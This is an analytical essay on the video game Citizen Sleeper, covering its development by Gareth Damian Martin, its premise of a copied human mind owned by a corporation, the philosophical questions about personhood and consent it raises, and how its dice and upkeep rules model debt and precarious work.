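# Citizen Sleeper and life as an emulated mind in a corporate-owned body

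## What Citizen Sleeper is and where it came from

*Citizen Sleeper* is a single-player science-fiction role-playing game. The player plays a Sleeper, a copy of a human mind that runs in an artificial body and counts as company property. Gareth Damian Martin, a British designer and writer who uses they/them, made nearly all of it under the studio name Jump Over the Age. The publisher Fellow Traveller released it on 5 May 2022.

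Damian Martin made nearly all of Citizen Sleeper themself. They told Couture (2023), in *How Citizen Sleeper was inspired by tabletop RPGs and gig work*, that they designed, built and wrote the game and did the 3D art and the interface. Guillaume Singelin, a French comics artist, worked with them on the characters, and Amos Roddy worked with them on the music and sound. Because the same person wrote the dialogue and set the price of food, critics who read the story and the rules as a single argument don't have to guess who was responsible for each.

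The game first came out on PC, Mac, Xbox and Nintendo Switch. According to Gematsu's *Citizen Sleeper and Citizen Sleeper 2* (2026), PlayStation versions followed on 31 March 2023 and a Switch 2 version, a free upgrade for owners of the Switch version, on 25 June 2026. The game is short for a role-playing game, with an average playthrough of six to eight hours according to the Epic Games Store. Three free episodes and a 2025 sequel, *Citizen Sleeper 2: Starward Vector*, expand the setting.

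### The premise

In this future, a person in debt can agree to have their mind copied. The copy, called an emulation, runs on a machine. It works in an artificial body, the frame, while the person it was copied from, the original, lies asleep. The player's Sleeper is one of these copies. It has escaped from Essen-Arp, the corporation that made it and claims to own it, aboard a freighter. It wakes on a space station called Erlin's Eye, where it knows nobody and remembers its original's life only vaguely. Essen-Arp wants it back and has bounty hunters looking for it. The frame also decays without regular doses of stabilizer, a drug that Essen-Arp makes.

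Press accounts differ on what happened to the original human. In an NPR report, Michigan Public's *How the gig economy inspired a cyberpunk video game* (2022), the human sells their flesh-and-blood body to the company, so the Sleeper could simply be the debtor in a new body. The game's author, Damian Martin, gave a different account before release, in PC Gamer's *Like most great sci-fi, Citizen Sleeper has something to say*. There, the original sleeps through the whole arrangement, wakes with the debt cleared and money in hand, and walks out. The author's account is the more reliable guide, and it means that the debtor still has a body and a life to return to, while the copy is left over.

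### Erlin's Eye

The Eye once belonged to a corporation called Solheim, which collapsed decades before the game begins and left the station and the thousands of people on it without an owner. A trade union called Havenage then became the leading power, and it shares control of the station with a criminal gang called Yatagan.

Damian Martin told Couture that they modelled the Eye on "no man's lands", settlements that were left out of state projects and had to govern themselves. Their main model was the Kowloon Walled City, a dense enclave in Hong Kong that the authorities largely left alone until its demolition in the 1990s. Films and games usually show such places as violent, but Damian Martin holds that people without an overarching authority mostly organise and build networks of support. Sometimes these communities copy the authoritarian structures they know and sometimes they make new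 ones, and "usually both". This is a little generous as history, since criminal gangs controlled much of the Walled City into the 1970s. But "usually both" fairly describes the Eye, which has a gang as well as a union that looks after its senior members first.

A player who follows the right stories also learns that the corporations never fully left. Both local powers have ties to a company, even though a Sleeper may come to the station hoping to find a place outside corporate reach. One of Havenage's leaders used to work for Solheim and plans to let another company break up the whole station for scrap. The head of Yatagan is a corpse that someone operates remotely through a brain implant, and his supply of stabilizer comes through contacts at Essen-Arp.

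### What the player does

Playing *Citizen Sleeper* is mostly reading. The screen shows the station from outside, with markers for the places the Sleeper can go, and each place has text, often beside a character portrait. At the start, the player picks one of three kinds of Sleeper, which Slant Magazine's *Citizen Sleeper Review* lists as Machinist, Extractor and Operator. The Sleeper first meets Dragos, a scrap merchant who offers work and an empty shipping container to sleep in. After some days Dragos, afraid of what Essen-Arp might do, breaks off contact, and from then on the player decides where to go.

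Each day in the game is called a cycle and begins with a roll of dice. After seeing the numbers, the player assigns each die to an action, such as working a shift in the shipyard or trying to break into the station's data network. High numbers generally bring better results, though low ones can be useful in the network. Many actions advance a clock, a segmented dial that fills as a task progresses or a threat approaches. A player may have one clock tracking a repair and another tracking a bounty hunter's approach, with too few dice to attend to both.

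Apart from getting food and medicine, the Sleeper uses dice mostly to spend time with other people. Lem works in the shipyard and is raising Mina, an orphaned refugee girl he took in. He wants berths for the two of them on the *Sidereal Horizon*, a generation ship (one built for a voyage longer than a lifetime), and the Sleeper can look after Mina while he works. Sabine is a doctor who can get stabilizer at a high price. Feng, a security specialist for Havenage, offers to disable the tracker in the Sleeper's frame if the Sleeper helps him investigate his own employers. Some of the station's minds were never human. One is a ship's navigation program, which is hiding in a vending machine from another program that hunts sentient AIs.

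Players don't have to meet every character. Damian Martin told Bea (2022), in *How the fight for bodily autonomy shaped 2022's most fascinating video game*, that they planned the game like a season of television, in which one character may fill an episode and then disappear for a while. But in the game, the player decides who appears. Damian Martin told Sports Illustrated that they wanted the player to sense that stories are always going on out of sight.

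The game has several endings, and in most of them the Sleeper leaves. It can board the *Sidereal Horizon*, alone or with Lem and Mina. It can join the crew of Ankhita, a mercenary who wants to quit. It can cut the connection to its frame and join a collective mind of plants and fungi in the Greenway, an overgrown part of the station with its own network. It can also refuse all of these and stay on the Eye.

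### Where the idea came from

When Damian Martin began making games, they had two in mind. One became *In Other Waters* (2020). The other was about a thief scraping by in a fantasy city and getting drawn into its politics. Damian Martin moved the setting to space, and that game became *Citizen Sleeper*.

Damian Martin had come to games from the arts, with a degree in puppetry, a doctorate in experimental literature and a day job designing graphics and video for theatre and exhibitions. They had also worked as a games critic, and Fellow Traveller credits them with founding *Heterotopias*, a magazine about games and architecture, which may help to explain why both early ideas start from a place. *In Other Waters* takes place in an alien ocean. The player is an artificial intelligence that assists Ellery Vas, a biologist who works for a mining corporation, and knows the planet only through instruments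 and what Vas reports. The first game therefore already cast the player as an artificial mind among company employees, but that mind keeps a human alive while she works, whereas the one in *Citizen Sleeper* does the labour itself and has to keep itself alive.

The rules came from tabletop role-playing games, in which a few people speak for their characters while one of them, the game master, describes the world, and dice settle what is in doubt. Damian Martin discovered these games late, at about thirty, through a podcast. They told Carter, in *Tracing Citizen Sleeper’s circuitous vector from tabletop to hit video game*, that they started with *Marielda*, a season of the show *Friends at the Table*, whose hosts play such games for an audience. Soon they were building *In Other Waters* by day and running a tabletop game called *Blades in the Dark* at night. They told Bea that they struggled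 with the story of *In Other Waters* but saw stories come easily from a handful of rules in the tabletop game. They wanted to make a city that way on a computer.

*Blades in the Dark* is about criminals who carry out risky heists in a dark, Victorian sort of fantasy city, so the abandoned thief was not far off. Its clocks went into *Citizen Sleeper* more or less directly. The dice took longer. Damian Martin told Carter that the earliest version had the factions of *Blades* and no dice at all. A later one had dice under the name of "energy cores", to make them look like part of the fiction, until Damian Martin decided that the disguise wasted everything people already associate with dice, luck above all. The reason for luck changed too. A thief in *Blades*, they explained to Couture, faces chance because of a choice to commit crimes. The Sleeper faces it as a sick refugee from an oppressive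 system. In the second case the player cannot put a bad roll down to the character's recklessness, and quite a lot of the game's feeling depends on that. (The borrowing has since run the other way. With the designer Alfred Valley, Damian Martin made *Cycles of the Eye*, a tabletop version for one player with a tarot deck, which they discuss with Carter, in *Flatmates in Space*.)

The video game Damian Martin credits most strongly as an influence is *Diaries of a Spaceport Janitor*, in which the player cleans up rubbish in a port full of aliens. They told Carter that it looked like *Star Wars* and played like their own life at the time, and that it convinced them a game like *Citizen Sleeper* was possible. *Mass Effect*, a popular series about a military commander who saves the galaxy, was a counter-example. Damian Martin loves it, but they told Bea that its hero, Commander Shepard, "reminds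 me of bosses I've had". They were interested in the background characters, such as bartenders and dock workers, and characters like these make up much of the cast of the Eye.

*Cowboy Bebop*, a Japanese animated series about bounty hunters who are usually broke, had a similar influence. Speaking to PC Gamer, Damian Martin singled out its "gig-work and loneliness and boredom", which most people remember less than its many gunfights. They and Singelin also studied the look of the show and of *Ghost in the Shell*, another animated classic.

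Both titles come up whenever people discuss cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction that grew up in the 1980s around overmighty corporations, invasive technology and people at the bottom of large cities. *Citizen Sleeper* belongs to it, a little uneasily. In Kotaku's *Citizen Sleeper Dev Wants To See Cyberpunk Genre Freed From Stagnation*, the reporter complains that cyberpunk has shrunk to a visual style. Damian Martin is also impatient with the genre, but for a different reason. To them it feels "stagnant" because its writers keep returning to what worried the novelist William Gibson and the film director Ridley Scott decades ago, such as the fear of Japanese economic dominance. Gibson, they argue, was writing about his own moment, and writers now should do the same. This explanation fits their practice better than the reporter's does, since they study *Ghost in the Shell* for its colours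 and don't object to the style. They replaced the genre's older worries with new ones, which came largely from their own years of insecure work in London.

### Life in the ruins

Another influence is Anna Tsing's anthropology book *The Mushroom at the End of the World*, which has the words "capitalist ruins" in its subtitle. Fellow Traveller sells the game with the line "Roleplaying in the ruins of interplanetary capitalism", and Damian Martin told PC Gamer that the phrase comes partly from Tsing's book. Tsing follows the trade in matsutake, a wild mushroom that fetches high prices in Japan and grows well in forests that people have disturbed, for instance by logging. She argues that precarity, living without secure work, income or status, has become the ordinary condition of life, and that people and other species still manage to make a living together in places that industry has used up.

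Damian Martin describes "ruins" as "what is left after capitalism has moved on". The Eye fits that well, as a company station whose company is gone but whose people have stayed and made something of it. The Greenway, where fungi and plants have grown into a mind inside an abandoned network, is close to a direct tribute. The Sleeper is a harder case, because Essen-Arp still wants its property back. But Tsing's mushrooms do not escape the market either. The pickers work without a boss or a wage, and dealers still turn what they find into an export good. A Sleeper on the Eye is free in roughly the same way, since no employer can give it orders but its body depends on a former owner's product.

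It is uncertain how much the book influenced the game. "Partly inspired" is PC Gamer's paraphrase. The interviewer in *The making of Citizen Sleeper with its creator*, from 2023, calls the book the core inspiration, but does not quote Damian Martin saying so. Readers have still taken up the connection. Chase (2025), in *Precarity under capitalist ruins in citizen sleeper*, an honours thesis at the University of Utah, treats the game as an interpretation of Tsing's idea.

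### Reception

Damian Martin began work on *Citizen Sleeper* in 2020, meaning to finish something experimental in under two years. In Pocketmags' *Sleeper Hit*, they recall being convinced just before release that it was a niche game that would not do very well.

Reviewers liked Citizen Sleeper. Its average critic score on Metacritic is 82 out of 100 on PC, 83 on Switch and 85 on Xbox Series X and S. Individual scores ran from 3.5 out of 5 at RPGamer to 9 out of 10 at Destructoid and Game Informer, and critics most consistently praised the writing and characters. In 2023 it won the Social Impact Award at the Game Developers Choice Awards, where it also received honourable mentions for best narrative and game of the year. The British Academy nominated it in four categories (British Game, Narrative, Original Property and Game Beyond Entertainment), but it won none. Juries seem to have noticed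 the writing and the social subject most.

The Digital Games Research Association (DiGRA) made *Citizen Sleeper* the featured game of the "Game Studies Scrimmage", a panel at its 2024 conference. According to DiGRA's *Program for Tuesday, July 2nd* (2024), the organisers choose a game that none of the panellists has played, and everyone gets two weeks with it before they meet to argue about it. Because the game had to be new to the panel, its selection should not be read as a scholarly honour.

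## Whether a Sleeper is a person or a product

The contract that creates a Sleeper clears the original's debt and offers the copy nothing. Damian Martin described the copy to PC Gamer as "a dead end of a life, meant to be deleted".

The finished game keeps to that description, and critics who finished it describe a copy. Cameron Kunzelman writes in The A.V. Club's *The Melancholy Realism of Citizen Sleeper* that the original is in cryogenic sleep somewhere else, and Renata Price, in Vice's *‘Citizen Sleeper’ Is a Game About Finding Home*, calls the original "a ghost of me that I never met". The game's opening could still mislead a player. The Sleeper recalls what it felt like "to be in a body that was indisputably yours", and the player chooses whether to remember that body or forget it. A copy would have this memory without ever having lived in the body, but taken alone, the line would also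 fit Michigan Public's version, in which a human sold their body and woke up in a new one.

Players still mix up the Sleeper and the person it was copied from. On TV Tropes, a wiki where fans catalogue storytelling devices, one entry says the Sleeper sold its own body, while another says it is a copy of the person who did. The two are easy to confuse because the game addresses the player as "you" and the Sleeper keeps a few of the original's memories. According to the wiki, copying destroys most of the memories, and the rest surface in vague dreams. The Sleeper doesn't know whether the memory loss is a side effect or the company's way of keeping it docile, and it never learns why the original signed.

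### The loophole

Under the law of this future, a Sleeper is a copy, which a company can own. Fellow Traveller, the publisher of *Citizen Sleeper*, says on its page for the game that Essen-Arp sees the player's character as "just property, one more asset". According to TV Tropes, companies use copied minds to get around a ban on anything close to a sentient AI, since the mind in the frame is officially human. A fan wiki is a weak source for the game's law, but the plot supports at least the existence of the ban, because the Eye's network contains a program whose sole purpose is to find sentient AIs.

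Essen-Arp has a better case for ownership than its use of bounty hunters suggests. It paid for the copying and built the frame, and an adult agreed to the arrangement and profits from it. The copy would not exist without the contract, so it can't easily complain that the contract left it worse off. Lawyers also often separate a thing's origin from its rights, as with a blood sample, which is human but which nobody thinks can own property.

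Essen-Arp's loophole requires the mind to be human enough to escape the ban but not human enough to have rights. A company lawyer could coherently defend both positions, which seem contradictory at first, by replying that "human" refers to the mind's origin in the first case and to its legal standing in the second.

Lawmakers may have banned sentient machines because they thought them dangerous, but a copied mind that can break into a station's data network looks dangerous too. If they wanted to stop companies from making minds for use, Sleepers are exactly what they should have banned. Exempting Sleepers makes most sense if a mind of human origin deserves more trust or respect than other minds, but then it is hard to see how such a mind could deserve no rights at all.

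Essen-Arp's own engineering also weakens the case that a Sleeper is a product. According to Vice's review, the frames have the full range of human sensation, including pain, because a copied mind could not bear the strain of anything less. Slant Magazine adds that sentience makes a Sleeper an efficient worker but also drives it to escape. The company therefore designs for a mind that feels and wants things, while relying on a law under which those feelings have no legal weight.

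In an essay also titled *Citizen Sleeper*, a law student who wants to regulate technology companies doubts that real law would do better. The student argues that existing rights assume a body, so an uploaded mind would lose its protections and could be tampered with like any other program. The student also argues that people who already struggle to grant rights to animals would be unlikely to grant them to software. The first argument only partly fits the Sleeper, since it has a body. The Sleeper's problem is that Essen-Arp owns that body as well.

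### How Essen-Arp enforces its claim

Essen-Arp relies on the tracker in the frame and on hired hunters. The first hunter, Ethan, finds the Sleeper and agrees to let it live as long as it pays his bar tab. About two weeks later, he discovers that Essen-Arp has cancelled his contract and given the job to Maywick, a more ruthless mercenary. Ethan then offers to protect the Sleeper if it helps him pay his debt to the bar's owner. If Feng has disabled the tracker by then, Maywick never arrives, and Ethan leaves the station. If the tracker still works, Ethan hands the Sleeper over to Maywick, even if it has helped him. Maywick shoots Ethan anyway, and the Sleeper picks up Ethan's gun and kills Maywick.

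Ethan regards the Sleeper as a machine, yet he treats it as a person when he extorts money from it, warns it and makes deals with it. He is also in debt himself, and he lives off a mind that somebody created to pay a debt. Fans at TV Tropes point out that Maywick looks robotic and bleeds black, and they suspect that he may be a kind of Sleeper too. If they are right, Essen-Arp is willing to contract with one artificial body to retrieve another.

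Most people on the Eye show little interest in the company's claim. Kunzelman observes in The A.V. Club that the cruelty in the game comes less from prejudice against an artificial person than from the corporate systems that control it. Disabling the tracker frees the Sleeper from pursuit but does not change who legally owns it. One player in the MetaFilter discussion *Citizen Sleeper (spoiler thread)* (2022) never quite stopped feeling that the Sleeper might have to run again.

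### Personhood as something the law grants

Damian Martin pointed out to PC Gamer that real societies also legislate who qualifies as a person or a citizen. Children of refugees can be born without a nationality or official identity, and lawmakers restrict trans people's access to healthcare. Damian Martin told Michigan Public that the Sleeper came partly from thinking, as a non-binary person, about "how citizenship is given and taken away from certain bodies". On this view, Sleepers are excluded by a rule that people wrote and could change, not by anything Essen-Arp discovered about copied minds.

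Damian Martin seems to treat personhood as more than a legal status. They describe the healthcare in question as something "we would otherwise consider a human right", and lawmakers can wrong people by withholding a right only if those people already have some claim to it. If personhood were only a legal status, the Sleeper would have no grounds for complaint, because it lacks that status. The game lets the player take the broader view, insisting at several points in the dialogue that the Sleeper is still a person.

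Damian Martin cautioned that the game "is not meant to be a metaphor for these experiences" and instead explores the conditions and logics that such a system creates. The caution is necessary because a stateless child is obviously human, whereas it is a real question whether a copied mind is a person. A reader who treats Sleepers as stand-ins for refugees or trans people applies that question to people about whom it should not arise. The parallel is in the procedure, where someone has to prove a status to an authority that may benefit from denying it.

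Players have still compared Sleepers closely with trans people. The blog essay *Playing the Nonbinary Future in Citizen Sleeper (a short rambling)* (2025) likens stabilizer to hormone therapy. Its author also recognises the situation of someone who goes by a name that isn't entirely theirs and feels human while others deny it. The comparison is limited because no company designed trans people, whereas the essay calls the Sleeper's gender "a technological invention", part of what the company built. Damian Martin described a looser, more personal connection, telling PC Gamer that they knew the idea of a body "that is somehow not yours" and that sabotages your life from depression and from feelings of depersonalisation while growing up.

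### Outgrowing the human

Essen-Arp and the Sleeper disagree about who counts as human, but both assume that being human is what matters. The Australian writer Daniel Ray rejects that assumption in *We are all posthuman* (2022), an essay for the magazine *Overland*. Reviewers had praised the game's "human heart", but Ray thinks they missed how much of the game concerns plants, data and minds that were never human, which he considers the most radical thing in it.

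Ray draws on Donna Haraway, an American theorist whose *A Cyborg Manifesto* uses the cyborg, part organism and part machine, as a political image. Haraway's cyborg is a product of the same industrial system that dominates it, but it has no original wholeness to return to and so no stake in keeping humans, animals and machines apart. Ray argues that everyone who lives and works through technology under capitalism is already a Sleeper of a sort, and that asking to be recognized as properly human means asking for a place in the system that separates humans from animals and machines. Ray also takes from the French theorists Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari the idea that recognizing one's exploitation isn't enough, and that people have to form new kinds of collective.

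Ray takes some evidence from what the screen shows. The player switches between a map of the station and a map of its data, and Ray sees the two as intertwined, since data also has to travel through something material. Further into the network the map ends, and the text describes "a storm of interchangeable points". Ray sees this as a glimpse of how existence could be without the categories that capitalism imposes.

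If a court declared that Sleepers are human, nothing would change for Navigator, the ship's program hiding in the vending machine. Ray can explain why that should bother us, which is harder to do with Damian Martin's argument from law.

Ray's position is not much use against Ethan, though. A Sleeper that drops its claim to be a person needs some other reason why nobody may own it. Ray's objection to a system that protects property over life is a start, but it doesn't distinguish Sleepers from other living things on the Eye, such as the mushrooms that people eat. The claim that we are all Sleepers is also somewhat hasty, because although most of *Overland*'s readers may be stuck in bad jobs, no employer owns their bodies.

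### Whether the original's consent binds the copy

If the player is right to think "I signed this", Essen-Arp can point to a contract. Critics of the game do not seem to have applied the philosopher Derek Parfit's work on personal identity, though it fits well. In his Branch-Line Case, a machine makes a perfect Replica of him on Mars but leaves him on Earth, where he will die of a heart attack within days. The two can talk to each other, but if Parfit pinches himself, the Replica feels nothing. He concluded that the Replica is exactly like him but is another person.

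Essen-Arp sells this same separation. The debtor wants somebody else to feel the work, so the arrangement is worth having only if the copy's suffering stays with the copy. But then the copy is a different person from the one who signed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) sets out the common thought that we may hold someone responsible for a past act only if they performed it. By that standard, the debtor has sold someone else into service, and the law student in *Citizen Sleeper* is about right that the original condemned copies to slavery in order to survive.

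The contract would still be unjustified if Essen-Arp argued the opposite, that the copy continues the debtor's mind and so inherits the debtor's promises. If the two are the same person when making promises, they should also be the same person when being paid, but only the debtor wakes up with money. The copy faces deletion, whereas even a harsh indenture usually sets a date when the worker goes free.

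Parfit also thought that the prospect facing the man on Earth is not nearly as bad as ordinary death, because being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. A company might use this view to tell a Sleeper not to mind deletion, since the original lives on. But Parfit's Replica shares the man's whole life up to the scan, and the man has only a few days left to grow apart from it. The Sleeper has lost most of its original's memories and gained others that the original will never have. For instance, the sleeping debtor knows nothing about the nine other Sleepers who, according to TV Tropes, planned the escape from Essen-Arp with the player's Sleeper but didn't get out.

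These points show that Essen-Arp can't use consent to settle the matter, but they don't prove that the copy is a person. The company's claim of ownership holds only if there is nobody in the frame who could be wronged, which is the point in dispute.

### Whether a mind needs a human origin

Anders Sandberg, a philosopher who has written on the ethics of brain emulation, argues that we should assume an emulation could have whatever mental properties the original had, and treat it accordingly. He would recommend this caution even though a sceptic could say that nobody is in the Sleeper's frame, and that the taste of mushroom liquor, which the game describes so lovingly, is just a signal in a machine. The advice is more useful to Ethan, who sees only the frame, than to the player of *Citizen Sleeper*, because the prose puts the player inside the Sleeper's sensations from the start.

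Sandberg's rule, however, depends on there being an original, and some minds on the Eye have none. Fans note that the game even draws these AIs differently. Human characters appear in colour with black outlines, and AIs in black and white with white outlines. The AIs' stories make this division between humans and AIs harder to defend.

Hunter, the program that looks for sentient AIs, attacks the Sleeper once it has broken into the network often enough. Essen-Arp's paperwork classes the Sleeper's mind as human, but Hunter apparently takes it for an AI. Hunter has itself exceeded its operating limits and become sentient. While the Sleeper carries Navigator's hardware between access ports, Navigator tricks Hunter into marking itself for deletion. Hunter's instinct for self-preservation stops it from following through, which traps it in an endless loop. Killer, the program that does the deleting,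 ranks above Hunter. By the time the Sleeper reaches it, Killer has decayed so far that it is blind and destroys data at random. The player can delete Killer or just shut it away, which would be an odd choice to offer if Killer were only a tool.

Navigator is the best case for protecting minds of non-human origin. It fled into the vending machine and describes the loss in clipped phrases: "had to reduce memory to fit. amputate self. but survived." Similarly, the Sleeper lost most of its memory on the way into a body that someone else designed. If that loss matters for the Sleeper, it is hard to explain why it shouldn't matter for Navigator without appealing to where each mind came from. Damian Martin wrote Navigator as a mind that fears, plans and feels gratitude, which doesn't show that a real program would feel any of this. But if Navigator does feel these things, a rule based on human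 origin wrongly excludes it from protection.

In Ankhita's story, the two kinds of mind compete. Ashton, a member of her crew, has stolen the shipmind, the AI that steers her ship, to house the mind of another Sleeper whose frame is close to death. Ankhita tracks him down with help from the player's Sleeper, kills both Ashton and the other Sleeper, and later regrets it. The player's Sleeper can refuse her payment. Price writes in Vice that she could have prevented the killing by stepping in, and that she remembered it for the rest of the game as the death of "someone like me".

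Ashton's plan assumes that a copied human mind can live in hardware built for an AI, so hardware can't be the difference between the two. But his sympathy is limited, because he treats the shipmind as a container. Ankhita treats it as a missing part. Neither of them leaves much room for the shipmind to have interests of its own, although Navigator, which was built for the same kind of work, plainly has some.

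### Leaving the frame

Once Killer is no longer a threat, Navigator gives the Sleeper the passcode to the Greenway's network. There the Sleeper meets the Gardener, an AI made to run the station's agriculture. The Gardener created the collective mind that lives in the network. It gives the Sleeper a seed that grows into an interface, which the game describes as the tool of the Sleeper's emulation. The Sleeper was copied with a device of this kind and can now use one to leave its frame. If it does, it wakes as part of the collective mind.

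Essen-Arp would lose an asset. It might also lose its legal argument, since a mind mixed with fungi and an AI is no longer a copy of any particular human and would presumably fall under the ban. The choice is more awkward for someone who holds Damian Martin's view. Only the owner of a body can give it up, so the Sleeper has never acted more like a person, but afterwards there may be no individual left to hold the rights it was denied. Ray has no such difficulty, and Ray's favourite ending, almost certainly this one, urges the Sleeper to "grow strange". A player in another MetaFilter thread, *The future is being made now* (2023), likewise thought an ending called "Grow Vast and Strange" was the most fitting for their character.

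Several critics and players refused the Gardener's offer. In TheGamer's *Citizen Sleeper's Only Correct Ending Is No Ending*, the reviewer was tempted to accept, because joining the Gardener would have meant looking after the whole station, but decided it was wrong to forsake the Sleeper's humanity. The reviewer also describes the Sleeper as neither human nor machine and perhaps greater than both, so Ray could fairly ask what humanity the Sleeper had to forsake.

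Price gives a better reason for keeping the frame. She reads the game as treating a body as a precondition for a human-like mind, and she stayed because "it was that body which bore this me". In that body, her Sleeper had learned the streets of the Lowend, the Eye's poorest district, and built ships and a small farm. Her argument is for one particular body with a history, whether or not that body is human. It also suggests that the Sleeper stopped being its original when it began to live in the frame, whatever the debtor had signed. A player in *Citizen Sleeper (spoiler thread)* also turned the Gardener down, and remembered the Sleeper waking in its failing body, holding the hand of the scientist who had helped it learn to grow its own medicine.

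## How the rules turn a body into a debt

A Sleeper has to pay for its frame for as long as it keeps it. The player tracks this upkeep on two meters: condition, which shows how far the frame has decayed, and energy, which shows how well fed the Sleeper is. Both affect the dice, which are the Sleeper's only means of earning anything.

### Dice, energy and condition

A Sleeper in good condition starts each cycle with five six-sided dice. Every action uses up one die, whether it is a shift at the bar or an afternoon looking after Mina.

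The Sleeper's skill at the task raises or lowers the die. The five skills are Engineer, Interface, Endure, Intuit and Engage, and each runs from -1 to +2, according to Gamepur's *Citizen Sleeper beginner’s guide*. A 6 therefore counts as a 5 when the relevant skill is at -1, and a 2 counts as a 4 when it is at +2. Finishing a quest, which the game calls a "drive", earns a point to spend on skills.

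The adjusted number decides which results are possible:

| Adjusted die | Good result | Neutral result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Certain | No | No |
| 5 | Possible | Possible | No |
| 3 or 4 | Possible | Most likely | Possible |
| 2 | Accounts differ | Possible | Possible |
| 1 | No | 50% | 50% |

The middle rows come from The A.V. Club's *Citizen Sleeper's dice rolls are even more brutal than its capitalist future* and from Renata Price's review in Vice. Neither these pieces nor the guides to the game give percentages for anything between 2 and 5. Price thinks a 2 can still produce a good result. David Wildgoose, in GamesHub's *On Citizen Sleeper and precarious survival in a capitalist world*, expected at best an even chance of a neutral one.

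The Escapist points out that low rolls are useful in the station's data network because each access point requires a specific number, usually a 1 or a 2. The Sleeper can sell the data it finds for 10 or 15 cryo, the station's currency, but Hunter attacks on every sixth attempt.

Energy has five units and drops by two each cycle. Condition falls by one bar each cycle whatever the player does, and faster when energy runs low. Damian Martin told Michigan Public that they wanted condition to feel like a slow decline and energy like a daily need, and that both were ways to "twist the knife on the player".

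The condition bar sits directly above the dice. When it shrinks until it no longer reaches the last die, the Sleeper wakes up the next cycle without that die. Gamepur's guide doesn't give the number of bars per die. With fewer dice, a sicker Sleeper can do less each cycle, including less of the work that would pay for its medicine.

### A bad morning

The Sleeper starts with no money, as Gamepur notes. It first works in Dragos's scrapyard, where cutting up hulls pays up to 15 cryo per die and salvaging by hand pays up to 10.

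Food is cheap compared with medicine. A cook called Emphis runs a mushroom stall where the first meal is free. According to Game Rant, each later meal there costs 15 cryo and restores three units of energy, while rations at the Overlook Bar cost 10 and restore two. Both work out to 5 cryo per unit, so the Sleeper needs about 10 cryo a cycle to replace the energy it loses overnight. Sabine, the doctor, gives the Sleeper one free dose of stabilizer, then charges 100 cryo for each further dose.

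Every few cycles a scrap freighter docks and needs unloading. The job pays 15 cryo whether the die turns out well or badly. A good result also restores some energy, but a bad one removes a bar of the Sleeper's condition, as much as a day of ordinary decay. The employer pays the same amount either way, and the worker bears the physical harm of any accident.

Suppose that decay has already cut the Sleeper to three dice. It has used its free dose, it has 30 cryo and two units of energy, and there is a freighter in dock. It rolls a 5 and two 1s. (This example leaves skills out.)

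The Sleeper puts the 5 on the freighter and earns 15 cryo without risk. If it then buys a meal from Emphis, it is back to 30. It can put the two 1s on the freighter as well and finish with 60 cryo. Each 1 has an even chance of removing a bar of condition, so the Sleeper has a one in four chance of losing no bars and a one in four chance of losing two. It also loses a bar overnight, whatever happens with the dice. If that takes the meter below the level needed for a third die, the Sleeper wakes up with two.

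The Sleeper could skip the meal and finish with 75 cryo, but its energy would reach zero overnight and its condition would fall faster. It could also use the 1s in the network, which avoids harm to the frame until Hunter appears. It can't afford the dose that day in any of these cases.

Losing dice also makes the same dose harder to afford. If every die earned 15 cryo, a generous assumption, and food cost 10 a cycle, a Sleeper with five dice would clear 65 cryo a cycle and could pay Sabine after two cycles. With two dice it would clear 20 and need five cycles, while its condition kept falling and it had no dice to spare for any character's story. The body works so much like a debt because a missed payment reduces the income available for the next one.

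The price of the drug also gives the Sleeper a reason to neglect itself. One dose fills the condition meter no matter how much was missing, so anyone who takes it early wastes part of what they paid for. Gamepur's guide sensibly advises players to wait until they need it. But a player who waits can lose a die, and one who waits too long ends up in the position just described.

Patrick Klepek, who interviewed Damian Martin for Vice, was nearly out of condition while he owed money to a bounty hunter. He bought the medicine and started the next cycle hungry and broke. A student commenting on an essay at Critical Video Game Studies said that choosing between food, medicine and money made scarcity real in a way *Star Wars* never had, although the pressure faded after a few days on the station.

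### Who pays and who collects

Damian Martin told Vice that the idea of managing a decaying artificial body dates from when the game was "just an idea about debt-slavery and precarity". They began with arrangements that keep people in a closed loop, and gave company towns and Uber drivers as examples.

In a company town the employer also owns the homes and shops, so it tends to get back the wages it pays. Erlin's Eye used to be one. According to TV Tropes, Feng, the security specialist, recalls that his parents worked in Solheim's mines, ate in its canteens and slept in berths they rented from it. Dragos runs a much smaller and kinder version, since he provides both the Sleeper's wages and its bed. He can still make the Sleeper choose between its job and its health. The Sleeper can find a dose of stabilizer by digging through a wrecked ship in his yard, but this makes Dragos so angry that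 he offers no more work.

The Uber comparison is about drivers who rent their cars from the company and pay for them out of their fares. Damian Martin described this to Michigan Public as a strong link between "the person who's paying you money and the person who's taking your money". Uber ran such a leasing business in the United States in the 2010s, though many drivers own their cars or rent them elsewhere.

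While the Sleeper worked for Essen-Arp, the company both used their labour and supplied the drug that kept them going. After the escape, the Sleeper earns wages on the Eye from Dragos, a bar or a freighter's crew, but the drug still comes from Essen-Arp through Yatagan, the gang that Sabine works for. Some of each 100 cryo presumably goes to the company too, although the plot doesn't show this. Sabine once worked for Essen-Arp and turned whistleblower against the Sleeper project, but she still charges the full price.

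The Sleeper is worse off than the driver in one respect, because it lives inside the body it is paying for and can't hand it back. A driver who has had enough can return the car and look for other work.

Damian Martin calls the frame's decay planned obsolescence, which means designing a product to fail so that its user must keep paying the maker. The term fits a little loosely, because a phone company that lets old phones slow down wants to sell new ones, while Essen-Arp wants to keep its workers and uses the decay to punish them for leaving. Damian Martin told Michigan Public that the body decays because somebody is using it "incorrectly", out of the company's reach. A closer parallel might be a machine that stops working when its owner takes it to an independent repair shop.

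The rest of the game's economy comes from Damian Martin's working life in London. They worked on zero-hours contracts, under which a company could call on them at any time but did not have to offer them any hours. They handed out flyers at Piccadilly Circus and stood watch in bars and museums. They also tested games for Sega, where hours of looking at different kinds of 3D image damaged their eyes. Their eyes recovered, but Damian Martin kept the idea that even a job that sounds fun can injure the person doing it.

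Damian Martin told Sports Illustrated that an employment agency might ring on a Saturday morning about a shift that night, on the one day of the week when they felt really sick. They went anyway, because refusing meant no further shifts and no money for rent. The Sleeper with two 1s and a freighter in dock has much the same decision to make. Damian Martin tested the rules with real dice and index cards before building them, and the first time they rolled three 1s it felt terrible, which convinced them the system was right.

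Emphis, the cook who gives the Sleeper its first free meal, was never copied, but an employer altered his body too and then had no more use for it. Symmetrical scars mark where he had access ports for the bone suit programme. Its recruiters promised those who joined that they would become supermen, but its owners later declared the programme unviable and shut it down. Damian Martin told Bea that labour has affected the mind or body of nearly every character, and that half of the characters are based on people Damian Martin met in agency jobs.

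### A body that feels hostile

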